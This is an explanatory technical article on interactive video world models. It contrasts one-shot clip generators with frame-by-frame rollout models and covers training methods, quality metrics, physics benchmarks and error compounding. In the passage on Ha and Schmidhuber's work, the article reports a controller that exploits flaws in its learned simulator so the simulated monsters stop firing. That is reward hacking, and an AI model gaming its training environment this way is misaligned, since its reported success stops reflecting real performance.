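# Interactive world models trained for step-by-step rollout compared with one-shot generative video models

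## What is a world model, and in what two ways can it generate a sequence?

A world model learns to predict future observations or states of an environment, usually given the actions someone takes in it. The environment might be a video game, a road junction, a robot's workbench, or a landscape that exists only as generated video. People use world models to play and explore, and engineers use them to train and test software agents, since simulated crashes cause no real damage. Many recent world models generate video and share most of their components with text-to-video models.

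A model can generate such a sequence in two ways. A one-shot model generates all the frames of a clip jointly. In an autoregressive rollout, the model generates one frame at a time, using the previous frame and a new action as input. A player can therefore see the latest frame before choosing the next action, which isn't possible with a one-shot model because the whole clip is finished before anyone sees any of it.

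### Environment, state, observation and action

The shooter game DOOM is a convenient example because a computer program determines everything that happens in it. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the neural game simulator GameNGen, uses DOOM to define the basic terms. The *state* is the content of the program's memory, including where the player stands, how much health is left, which doors are open and where every monster is. The *observation* is the picture on the screen. An *action* is a key press. The *environment* is all of this together with two rules, one that turns a state into a picture and one that turns a state and a key press into the next state, possibly with some randomness.

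An observation usually contains less information than the state. A player in front of a closed door can't see the monster behind it, but the monster is still in the game's memory and will matter when the door opens. A model that receives only pictures has to infer the hidden parts of the state from earlier pictures.

Usage varies on how much a model must represent to count as a world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that researchers in reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) often use the term narrowly, for a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, plus a second function that predicts the reward. Elsewhere the term covers almost any general-purpose simulator. Many video models keep no explicit state. In GameNGen, as *MultiGen* (2026) describes it, the state is a fixed-length window of the most recent frames. If the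 player sees a monster, shuts the door and waits until the last frame showing the monster has left the window, the model's input no longer records the monster directly.

For video models, the more useful test is what the model does for its user. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats "world model" as a role that a video generator can fill, whatever its internal design. The generator must predict what follows from an action, and a long, plausible video is not enough to show that it can. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements for an *interactive* world model. It must run in a closed loop, where the user chooses each action after seeing the latest output, keep the world consistent over many rounds, and respond fast enough to feel live.

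The idea predates video generators. Jürgen Schmidhuber described controllers with a built-in predictive network in 1990, and *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the term popular in deep learning. Their agent had three parts. A network V compressed each frame into a short vector $z$. A recurrent network M used the action, the current vector and its own memory $h_t$ to predict a probability distribution over the next vector, $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$. A tiny controller C picked the actions. On a car-racing task that counts as solved at 900 points, a controller with access to V alone averaged 632, and one with access to both V and M averaged 906. They then trained a controller for a DOOM scenario, in which the player dodges fireballs, entirely inside M's rollout, which they called a dream. In early versions, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters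 from firing. They fixed this by making M's sampling more random, through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the dream but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. At 1.15, it averaged 918 in the dream and 1,092 in the real game, where 750 counts as solving the task.

### One distribution, two ways to sample it

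The frames of a clip are $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the user's initial input (such as a text prompt or an opening image) is $c$, and the action at step $k$ is $a_k$. The shorthand $x_{<k}$ means all frames before frame $k$, and $a_{\le k}$ means all actions up to and including step $k$.

| | One-shot model | Autoregressive rollout |
|---|---|---|
| What it samples | $p(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid c)$ | $\prod_{k=1}^{T} p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, a_{\le k})$ |
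| Input at the start | $c$, complete | an opening frame or prompt |
| Input along the way | none | one action per step |
| Output | the whole clip at once | one frame at a time |

The two formulas look like rival theories of video, and they aren't. The chain rule of probability turns any joint distribution into a product of next-step distributions:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{T} p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, c).$$

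Suppose a door opens in DOOM, and a monster stands behind it in the first frame with probability 0.2. If it is there, it is still there in the second frame with probability 0.5. A one-shot model samples both frames together and should produce a monster in both in 10% of its clips. A rollout model samples a first frame, which has a monster 20% of the time, then samples a second frame that keeps the monster half of the time, so it also produces a monster in both frames in 10% of its clips. Perfect models of the two kinds would produce any given clip equally often, so nobody could tell which model had made a set of finished clips.

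The choice between the two methods matters because real models are imperfect and people want to intervene partway through a sequence. One difference is the input available for each frame. A one-shot model refines frame 10 alongside a rough draft of frame 50, so it can adjust each to fit the other. A rollout model works from frames 1 to 9 and must finalize frame 10 before it generates any later frames.

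The rollout needs action $a_k$ only at step $k$, when frame $k-1$ is already on the screen. A one-shot model can also take actions, for instance a camera path as part of $c$, but it needs the full list before it starts. The equality above therefore needs care when actions are included. Suppose the training data come from a human player who fires at step 11 because a monster appeared in frame 10. A one-shot model that receives the whole list of key presses can infer the monster from the shot, so its frame 10 depends on a later action. More generally, $p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, a_{\le T})$ differs from $p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, a_{\le k})$ whenever later actions carry information about earlier frames, which they nearly always do when the player reacts to the screen. This dependence is harmless for reconstructing a recorded session, but it makes the model a poor guide to what would happen if the player fired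 now.

The two also differ in how closely their training matches their use. A one-shot model learns from whole clips and generates whole clips. A rollout model commonly learns to predict a single step from recorded history, but when it runs, it predicts thousands of steps from its own earlier outputs. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

### How a model makes a frame

Neither formula specifies how the model draws a frame from its distribution. Most video models first use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images, to turn each frame into a *latent frame*, a much smaller grid of numbers. Valevski and colleagues built GameNGen on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose autoencoder replaces the 192 colour values in each patch of 8 by 8 pixels with four numbers, making the latent frame 48 times smaller. The generator works only on latent frames, and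 the autoencoder's second network, the decoder, turns its results back into pixels.

*Diffusion* is the commonest way to produce latent frames. During training, the procedure takes a clean latent frame $x$, draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-rCM*, give the simplest recipe:

$$x^{(\tau)} = (1-\tau)\,x + \tau\,\epsilon,$$

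where the noise level $\tau$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture and the value of $\tau$, and learns to predict $\epsilon - x$, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, asks the network for that direction, takes a small step against it, and repeats until $\tau$ reaches 0. Standard models take 50 steps or so, and faster ones take a handful. These denoising steps are separate from the steps of a rollout. A one-shot model denoises all its frames side by side, so it may need 50 passes through the network to make its single clip.

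The alternative is to treat video like text. An encoder matches each small piece of the video to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which turns the clip into a string of symbols, or *tokens*. The model then does *next-token prediction*, as a language model does. It assigns a probability to every entry in the codebook, draws one, appends it to the string and repeats. VideoPoet generates video this way, without diffusion. SMART, a traffic simulator from 2024, applies the same principle to vehicles, with tokens that stand for short pieces of motion. Rounding each piece of video to the nearest codebook entry discards detail, and *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weaker picture quality of many token models to this loss.

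### Attention masks and the key-value cache

Nearly all of these systems now run on transformers, networks in which every token can draw information from other tokens through an operation called attention. (In a diffusion transformer "token" means a patch of a latent frame, with no codebook involved.) For each token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens to obtain weights, then adds up their values using those weights. *AR-Edit* (2026) writes the operation as

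$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and $M$ is a mask. In *bidirectional attention* every entry of $M$ is zero, so every frame can draw on every other, later ones included. The text-to-video model Wan 2.1 works like this. In *causal attention* the entry is minus infinity wherever a token would look at a future frame. The softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero, and the future disappears from the calculation.

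Many models fall between these two methods. They generate video in chunks, which are short groups of frames made jointly, one group after another. A mask hides later chunks but lets frames within a chunk attend to one another. The chunk length determines where a model falls on this scale, from strict frame-by-frame causality when each chunk is a single frame to a fully bidirectional model when one chunk spans the whole clip and the mask hides nothing.

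A causal mask also saves a lot of computation. Since frame 1 can't draw on frame 2, its keys and values stay the same however long the video gets. The model can compute them once and store them in a *key-value cache*. At frame 100, it computes queries for that frame only and looks up the stored keys and values of earlier frames. According to *Video World Models*, an online tutorial, the computation per new frame then grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of its square. Huang and colleagues cap this computation by keeping a fixed number of recent frames in the cache and dropping the oldest as each new one is added. Unlike a language model, a diffusion model normally makes an extra pass over each finished frame to store clean keys and values, because those it computed during denoising came from a noisy version. Zheng and colleagues count five network passes per chunk for a model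 with four denoising steps.

Rui, Mao and colleagues (2026) show in *BiWM* that a rollout doesn't require causal attention. Their model generates video chunk by chunk and accepts a camera command for each chunk. Each time, it also re-encodes the visible history and lets the old frames attend to the new ones. On their account, a model is causal if its internal representation of past frames can no longer change, regardless of how many frames it produces at a time. They give up some of the computation that caching saves, in the hope that the model can correct its representation of past frames.

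### Why "diffusion versus autoregressive" is the wrong contrast

"Autoregressive" and "diffusion" describe two separate choices, though discussions of video models often use the first to mean rollout and the second to mean one-shot generation. "Autoregressive" describes how a model gets from one frame to the next, and "diffusion" describes how it produces its output, whether that is one frame or a whole clip. Huang and colleagues combine the two in a model that follows the chain rule from frame to frame and samples each frame from $p(x_k \mid x_{<k})$ by denoising from noise, with the earlier frames as context. GameNGen and DIAMOND, a world model for Atari games, also roll out frame by frame and use diffusion inside every frame. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) groups them together. Other models use only one of the two methods, such as VideoPoet, which is autoregressive, and Wan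 2.1, which uses diffusion.

Fan and colleagues add streaming as another independent property. A streaming model outputs its early frames before it has generated the later ones, but it may be following a fixed prompt and be unable to accept new commands.

*Rolling diffusion* methods fall between the two categories. The model works on a window of frames at once, with little noise on the nearest frame and progressively more on later ones. When it finishes a frame, it outputs that frame, shifts the window forward and adds fresh noise at the far end. The output arrives frame by frame and looks like a rollout, but later frames are already partly formed. For example, when frame 10 appears, the model may have already started on frames 11 to 15, so if a player turns left at that moment, the next few frames will carry on much as before. Huang and colleagues therefore don't count these methods as strictly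 autoregressive, which seems right for interactive uses.

### Three meanings of "trained for rollout"

A model can generate a rollout even if it never generated one during training. In papers, "trained for autoregressive generation" can refer to any of three procedures, which differ in the history the model receives during training.

The simplest training method is *teacher forcing*, in which the model learns to denoise frame $k$ given the recorded frames before it. Training is stable and computationally efficient because a suitable mask lets the network train on every frame of a clip in parallel. In the DOOM example, the model is given recorded frames of a door sliding open and learns to generate the recorded frame that comes next.

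Another approach trains the model on recorded history that has been deliberately corrupted. In *Diffusion Forcing*, Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024) give each token in the sequence its own independently chosen noise level, so the training context ranges from clean to unrecognisable. Valevski and colleagues use a simpler method, adding a random amount of noise to the context frames and telling the network how much. The door in those frames is now grainy, and the model learns to continue the scene anyway. They still describe their training as teacher forcing, so these labels are used loosely. Zheng and colleagues object that random noise doesn't imitate a model's own mistakes well, such as a door that has grown slightly too wide.

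*Self forcing*, the method of Huang and colleagues, trains the model on its actual mistakes. During training, the model generates a whole clip from its own earlier outputs, including the cache, as it will in use. If it draws a door too wide, the next frame has to follow from that door. No recording shows what comes after that particular door, so the ordinary training signal is unavailable. The loss instead applies to the clip as a whole and measures how closely the distribution of generated videos matches that of real ones. In practice, a large pretrained model often stands in for the real videos. The procedure also takes a lot of computation because frames have to be generated one after another. Huang and colleagues reduce the computation by using few denoising steps and sending the training signal back through only one of them per frame. Even so, they apply the method as a finishing stage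 to a model that has already learned to make video by other means.

### Four measures of quality

Four scores recur in this literature.

- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares a generated image with the true one pixel by pixel and expresses the average squared error in decibels, with higher values better; a typical error of 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 gives about 30.
- **LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the same two images through the internal features of a neural network, which tracks human judgement better than raw pixels do, with lower values better.
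- **FID** (Fréchet inception distance) takes a large set of generated images and a large set of real ones and measures how far apart the two sets lie in a network's feature space, with lower values better.
- **FVD** (Fréchet video distance) does the same for sets of video clips, so that it also registers unnatural motion.

PSNR and LPIPS compare each generated frame with a true one, which makes them awkward for rollouts. Valevski and colleagues found that GameNGen's frames often diverge from the recorded game after a few steps, mostly because small differences in the player's speed add up. Both scores then get worse (PSNR falls and LPIPS rises) even though the picture still looks like DOOM. FID and FVD avoid this problem because they don't compare individual frames. But they also don't measure whether the model responds to the player's input, so a model that ignored the keyboard and produced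 convincing DOOM footage could still get an excellent FVD.

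## How does a one-shot video model make a clip, and why can a user not steer it midway?

Wan 2.1 is a good worked example of one-shot generation because Alibaba released the model openly and published its dimensions in a technical report, *Wan* (2025).

### From noise to a five-second clip

A typical Wan clip has 81 frames of 1280 by 720 pixels and lasts about five seconds at 16 frames per second. With three colour values per pixel, that comes to about 224 million numbers. Like GameNGen's autoencoder, Wan's shrinks the height and width by a factor of eight each, but it also compresses time. The first frame gets its own latent frame, and each later group of four frames shares one, so the clip becomes 1 + 80/4 = 21 latent frames. Each latent frame is a grid of 160 by 90 positions with 16 numbers at every position, which brings the total down to about 4.8 million numbers, 46 times fewer.

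The transformer merges each two-by-two block of positions into one token. Each latent frame therefore yields 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens, and the clip's 21 latent frames yield 75,600.

For a new clip there is no video to encode, so the program fills all 21 latent frames with random noise. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes the same start for the video model Sora. The program lays out noisy patches in a grid whose size sets the video's resolution and length. A user can ask for a longer or wider clip only at this point.

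Let $Z^{(\tau)}$ stand for all the latent frames at noise level $\tau$. One denoising step of size $\Delta$ is

$$Z^{(\tau-\Delta)} = Z^{(\tau)} - \Delta \, v_\theta\!\left(Z^{(\tau)}, \tau, c\right),$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction from the clean clip to the noise, and $c$ is the prompt. To compute it, every token attends to all 75,600 tokens of the clip and, in a separate attention layer, to the encoded text of the prompt. Wan takes around 50 of these steps. At each one it normally runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two results so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. This technique, classifier-free guidance, brings the total to about 100 passes. The Wan team noticed that many intermediate results barely change from step to step, and reusing them made the 14-billion-parameter version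 of the model 1.62 times faster.

The formula has a single $\tau$ for the whole clip. Halfway through, every frame is half noise, and all of them become clean together at $\tau = 0$. Wan's decoder then works through the latent frames in order, so it could output frame 1 before decoding frame 81, but it can't start until the last denoising step is finished.

### What it costs to double the length

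*Wan* gives the transformer's main computing cost as

$$L\left(\alpha\, b\, s\, h^2 + \beta\, b\, s^2 h\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $b$ the number of clips processed together, $s$ the number of tokens per clip and $h$ the length of the vector that represents each token; $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The term with $h^2$ covers the layers that process each token separately, and it grows in proportion to the length of the clip. The term with $s^2$ is attention, which compares every token with every other.

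| | 5-second clip | 10-second clip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 81 | 161 | 1.99 |
| Latent frames | 21 | 41 | 1.95 |
| Tokens | 75,600 | 147,600 | 1.95 |
| Pairs of tokens in attention | 5.7 billion | 21.8 billion | 3.81 |

The network repeats these comparisons in every layer on every pass. Doubling the clip's length therefore multiplies the computation by between two and four, approaching four as clips get longer. Two separate five-second clips would need only 11.4 billion pairs, but the network could not use anything in one clip to generate the other.

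*Wan* reports that attention can take up to 95% of the training time at one million tokens, or about 70 seconds of video at this resolution. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on a sequence that long would also need more than eight terabytes of memory for intermediate results. The team trained on five-second clips. OpenAI's largest Sora model generated clips up to a minute long.

### What joint generation buys

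Suppose the prompt asks for a basketball player who scores from a distance. After ten steps or so, the rough draft may show the ball leaving the player's hand at a low angle but dropping steeply through the hoop, which doesn't fit the throw. At the next step, the tokens for the throw and the landing attend to each other, so the throw can get steeper, the landing can get flatter, or both can change a little. A rollout would already have finalized the throw, so the landing would have to match it.

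The same mechanism helps a face or a coat stay the same across the clip, since no frame has to be fixed first for the others to copy. It also allows edits that an ordinary forward rollout can't make. OpenAI had Sora extend a segment of generated video backwards in time, producing three videos with different beginnings and the same ending. Sora could also fill in a transition between two unrelated videos and extend a clip in both directions to form a seamless loop.

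The drawback is that a user cannot step in partway through the clip, because no part of it is finished before the rest. Stopping Wan after 25 of its 50 steps gives a blurry draft of all five seconds and no finished frames. A program could swap the prompt at that point, but the new prompt would then affect every frame, including the first, for all the remaining steps.

### Why the model can't use an action chosen at frame 10

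A one-shot model trained on DOOM might accept an opening image and a list of 81 key presses. It could follow a list such as "walk forward throughout" or "walk forward for ten frames, then step back". A player would rather use a rule such as "walk forward, but step back if frame 10 shows a monster". The model can't accept that rule because it needs key 11 before frame 10 exists.

If the player generates a clip for each list and picks one afterwards, the two clips may already differ at frame 10, even if they start from identical noise, because later keys can influence that frame, as in the earlier example of the player's shot. The player might see a monster in the "walk forward" clip, switch to the "step back" clip and find an empty corridor. Covering every list would also take too many clips. With just two possible keys for each of the 20 latent frames after the first, there are $2^{20}$ lists,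 or slightly more than a million.

A model that takes a fixed list of actions can still help a planner compare several complete plans before choosing one.

### Extending a clip is already a rollout

The obvious fix is to hold the first ten frames fixed and regenerate the rest with the new key presses, which many video models can do. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave their model its opening frames in a simple way. They padded the known frames with blank ones to the full length of the clip, added a mask marking which frames were real, and fed both to the network alongside the noise. The network could then use the known frames as it denoised the clip.

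A program can extend a finished clip by supplying its last few frames as the opening of the next one. If Wan carried over five frames each time, every further clip would add 76 new frames, or 4.75 seconds. This produces a rollout in large chunks, each generated in one shot, and the user can change the instruction between chunks. But a player who spots the monster early in a chunk still has to watch the rest of it and then wait for the next one to be generated. Shorter chunks reduce this delay, and other work retrains one-shot models to produce them in real time.

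Extending a clip also has the weaknesses of a rollout, such as a short memory, because the model no longer has access to anything that left the picture before the last five frames.

Being able to continue a video also doesn't ensure that a model will follow the user's controls. In *Astra*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2025) adapted a pretrained video model to generate chunk by chunk in response to actions such as camera moves and robot commands. They found that a longer history made the video more consistent but the model less responsive, an effect they call visual inertia. Most recorded footage moves smoothly, so a model can predict it quite well by continuing the existing motion without using the controls. Like Valevski and colleagues, they added noise to the history during training, but their purpose was to make the model rely less on past frames and more on the action.

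### Does a world model have to be interactive?

OpenAI's report started the argument over whether clip generators count as world models. It presented Sora as evidence that scaling up video models is a promising route to general simulators of the physical world. The evidence was a set of examples in which scenes kept their three-dimensional shape as the camera moved, people often persisted after they left the frame, a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man's bites left marks in his burger. OpenAI also reported that glass didn't shatter properly, food didn't always change when someone ate it, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

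When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora rendered a plausible Minecraft world and also controlled the player in it. The user could only watch the finished clip, with no way to control the player.

Zhu and colleagues don't count one-shot text-to-video models as world models. They argue that the defining property of a world model is interactivity, the ability to adapt to any action at any moment. A prompt that describes the whole scene in advance doesn't provide that ability.

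The strongest objection to the definition in *Astra* is that it excludes a valid kind of prediction. Fan and colleagues' definition allows a video world model to take a whole list of proposed future controls and predict several steps under them, to inform a planning decision. A one-shot model that accepts key presses would meet their definition if its predictions follow the controls, but it would not meet the one in *Astra*. Sora fits neither definition well, because a prompt such as "a player explores a cave" leaves the player's actions up to the model.

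Interactivity also doesn't guarantee that a model predicts the consequences of actions correctly. A driving model could respond instantly to every turn of the wheel and still let cars pass through one another. Most of the experimental work concerns the accuracy of these predictions rather than whether a model accepts actions.

### Do video models learn physics or copy examples?

Clips of falling objects are weak evidence on this point. *Can World Simulators Reason?*, a 2025 benchmark paper, credits Google's Veo 3 with a clip of a basketball that bounces downstairs while respecting gravity and conserving momentum. But *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that an apple in a generated video may fall because the model has captured the scene's dynamics, or simply because the prompt said that it falls.

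Kang and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out text. They trained video diffusion models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes in which the opening frames determine everything that follows. Each scene showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding elastically, or a ball following a parabola under gravity. The model took the first three frames as input and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. A program measured the balls' velocities in the generated video and compared them with the simulator's. The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and most of the models had between 22 million and 310 million parameters.

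The results were close to perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range. In the constant-speed task, the largest of these models, trained on the most data, had an average velocity error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for the measuring program itself on true videos. Outside that range, the same model's error was 0.427. More training data didn't steadily reduce the out-of-range error (a medium-sized model scored 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew), and a still larger model with 456 million parameters didn't help either.

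Further tests by Kang and colleagues indicate that the models imitated the most similar training example, which the researchers call "case-based" behaviour. When a model trained only on slow and fast balls, with a wide gap between the two speeds, was shown a ball of medium speed, the ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled one of the training groups. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball that was moving right turn round and move left. Another, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball straight after the opening frames, and there were no exceptions in the 1,400 test cases for colour and shape. The researchers report that the models matched examples by colour first, then size, velocity and shape.

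A law of motion would apply at any speed, so these results count strongly against the idea that the models had learned one. They are weaker evidence about how useful a large video model can be. When the gap in the training speeds was small, the models filled it in correctly. In the collision task, errors also stayed low for missing speed combinations surrounded on all sides by training examples. A defender of scaling can argue that footage from the whole internet leaves few gaps, so most practical requests fall between known cases.

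Another of their experiments gives this argument some support. In a simulator where balls, bars and jars fall and collide, each scene combined a red ball with four of eight object types. The researchers held out ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Human judges found physically implausible behaviour in 67% of the test videos when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18% with 30, and 10% with 60. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the amount of data. Their design doesn't fully separate the two, because each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the training set grew tenfold as well. They also doubt that real data can cover everything, because a robot's joint angles, camera positions and object speeds vary continuously and can combine in endless ways.

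*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the most ambitious case for the other side. The researchers gave Veo 3 an opening image and an instruction, let it generate an eight-second clip, and checked whether the clip solved a task for which nobody had specifically trained it. They analysed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks judged by eye and seven scored numerically. In one of the scored tasks, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. On mazes of five by five cells, Veo 3 found a valid path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

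That is a large improvement for a model that learned to make videos, but it doesn't answer Kang and colleagues. The physics tasks, such as buoyancy and air resistance, were all judged by eye, with twelve attempts each, and the researchers treated any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. Ten attempts at a maze are fine if somebody can check the answers, but a simulator has to be right the first time because an agent usually can't tell which of ten futures is correct. Veo 3 also scored below chance on visual analogies that involve reflection or rotation.

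Wiedemer and colleagues reply that such scores are a lower bound, because a failure may reflect a poor choice of prompt. The same maze, for example, can appear as a black-and-white grid or a photorealistic floor plan. When the task was to complete symmetrical patterns, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns. This is a good defence of what the model could do under ideal conditions, but such sensitivity to prompts is a weakness in a simulator, since physics shouldn't depend on the wording of a request.

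They also compare the frames of a generated video to a language model's written reasoning steps, and call this a "chain of frames". The comparison is loose for a model that denoises its frames together, because a language model fixes each step before generating the next, while this kind of video model can draft the whole path through the maze at once and adjust the start to fit the end. Mazes may suit one-shot generation for this reason.

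### The evidence from 2026

*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest test of whether video models respond to physical conditions that the user specifies. The researchers built simulated scenes of 20 everyday interactions, such as a book that slides into a can and may tip it onto a shelf. They gave ten image-to-video models an opening frame and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction or initial speed, and collected 4,000 videos. To estimate the gravity in a generated video, they replayed the scene in a physics simulator at many settings and chose the one whose motion matched best. On videos from the simulator itself, this method recovered gravity with an error of 3.6%.

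The models barely reacted to the numbers in the prompts. Within a scene, the rank correlation between the gravity in the prompt and the gravity in the video (1 would mean that they always rise together) was between −0.13 and +0.16 for the ten models, compared with +0.77 for the true videos. When given a prompt for the Moon, where gravity is 1.62 m/s², MiniMax-H3, the model that followed gravity and friction best, produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², which is closer to Earth's 9.8. This fits the case-based account rather well, since nearly all footage comes from Earth, although the test wasn't designed to settle the cause.

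Li and colleagues also used pairs of scenes in which a small change flips the outcome. For example, a fast-moving book tips the can onto the shelf, while a slower one leaves it on the table. The best model, a version of Wan 2.2, got both outcomes right in 42% of the pairs that the automatic checker could judge, with prompts that described the expected outcome. MiniMax-H3 was right on about two thirds of single scenes close to such a tipping point, but on no more than 23% of the pairs. Models often fail to produce an outcome even when the prompt describes it.

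Ordinary image scores did not reflect any of this. A video that repeated the opening frame beat every model on PSNR, because a frame where an object stays still often matches the true frame more closely than one where it moves to the wrong place.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their simulated videos, which pair stated values with the resulting motion, and its errors fell even for types of interaction it had never seen in training. The improvement carried over to real videos. Using a separate encoder for the numbers, instead of plain text alone, reduced the errors further. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from training data that rarely includes the strength of gravity, and that part looks fixable.

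## Why do errors compound when a model is fed its own outputs?

In a step-by-step rollout, each generated frame becomes input for the next, so a small mistake, such as giving a ball the wrong speed, can cause larger ones. A one-shot model can make the same mistake, but the error doesn't carry over beyond the clip. Much of the compounding in rollouts comes from exposure bias, a mismatch in which the model is trained on recorded frames but runs on frames it generated.

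### How a soft edge becomes a ruined picture

Suppose a DOOM model was trained by teacher forcing with a context of 20 frames. A rollout starts from 20 recorded frames of a closed door. The first generated frame is almost right, but the door's edges are slightly too soft. The context for the second frame holds 19 recorded frames and the soft one. Neighbouring frames in a recording are about equally sharp, so the model has learned to match the sharpness of the latest frame. It copies the softness and adds a little more. After 20 steps, the context contains only generated frames. No training example showed what follows a blurred door, so the model's response to one depends on how it happens to generalize.

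Write $\ell_\theta(h)$ for the model's error in predicting the next frame from a history $h$. Training reduces the first of these averages, and the quality of a rollout depends on the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim p}\,[\ell_\theta(h)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{h \sim p_\theta}\,[\ell_\theta(h)],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of recorded histories and $p_\theta$ the distribution of histories that the model generates. The first can be tiny while the second is large. In video, according to Po, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *BAgger*, the damage typically shows up as oversaturated colours, overly smooth surfaces and less varied motion.

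### Damping and amplification

A short derivation shows how fast errors can grow. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, give it for any learned model of a changing state. Let $f$ be the true rule that turns one state into the next and $\hat f$ the learned one. The true sequence is $x_t$, the rollout is $\hat x_t$, and $e_t = \|\hat x_t - x_t\|$ is the distance between them. The derivation needs two assumptions. From any true state, the model's one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$. And if two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, the model's outputs are at most $L\,d$ apart ($L$ is called the Lipschitz constant). Then

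$$e_{t+1} = \|\hat f(\hat x_t) - f(x_t)\| \le \|\hat f(\hat x_t) - \hat f(x_t)\| + \|\hat f(x_t) - f(x_t)\| \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the old error after the model has processed it, and the second is the new error. In the worst case $e_{t+1} = L e_t + \varepsilon$. Starting from $e_0 = 0$, this adds up to

$$e_T = \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1},$$

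or simply $T\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the results are:

| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 200 | 0.100 | 2.0 | 3,458 |

All three models are equally accurate over one step. At $L = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 0.1, because at 0.1 the model removes 0.01 of old error per step, exactly as much as it adds. At $L = 1.05$, even a tenfold cut in $\varepsilon$ delays the error from reaching any given level by fewer than 50 steps. Over a long rollout, the error depends most on whether the model damps or amplifies past errors.

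These figures are upper limits. Pixel values also have a maximum, so the error in a generated video levels off once the picture bears no relation to the true one.

A lower $L$ isn't always better, though. A model that produced the same frame for every input would have $L = 0$ and be useless. If the player stands one step further to the left, the next frame has to preserve that difference, so $L$ should be about 1 for the player's position. GameNGen's rollouts drift from the recorded game in this way, as small differences in speed add up. But the game never produces a blurred door, so a good model would restore the door's edges. The model should therefore damp errors that produce frames the game could never show, while preserving differences between frames it could show. Teacher forcing keeps $\varepsilon$ small but doesn't teach this directly. It never supplies a blurred door as input, so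 it puts little constraint on what the model does with one.

*TriTD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, applies the same recursion to chunks of video and adds a term for any difference between the context's noise levels in training and in use. In a rollout of $C$ chunks, an error made in chunk $c$ contributes to the total error with weight $(1 - L^{C-c+1})/(1 - L)$. For ten chunks and $L = 1.05$, an error in the first chunk counts 12.6 times as much as one in the last. Even at $L = 0.9$ it counts 6.5 times as much, because it carries into more chunks.

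### Why one mistake can cost the rest of the sequence

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, had this problem long before video models did. A program that copies a driver's steering also affects what it will see next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the loss at each of $T$ steps is between 0 and 1, and the program departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the *expert* encounters. The program's expected loss then exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. The program has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, each with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and after that mistake it may face situations it has never seen and incur the maximum loss at every remaining step. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$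 and $T = 200$, the limit is 40. It would be 0.2 if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

The limit is realistic for some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006), whose formula also describes a simple door. A recording shows the door closed for 200 frames. A model copies the door's state from the previous frame and gets it wrong 1% of the time. Given the recorded frame at every step, it makes two mistakes on average. In a rollout, one slip leaves the door open, and the model then copies the open door correctly until another slip happens to close it. The expected number of wrong frames is

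$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2} \approx 76.$$

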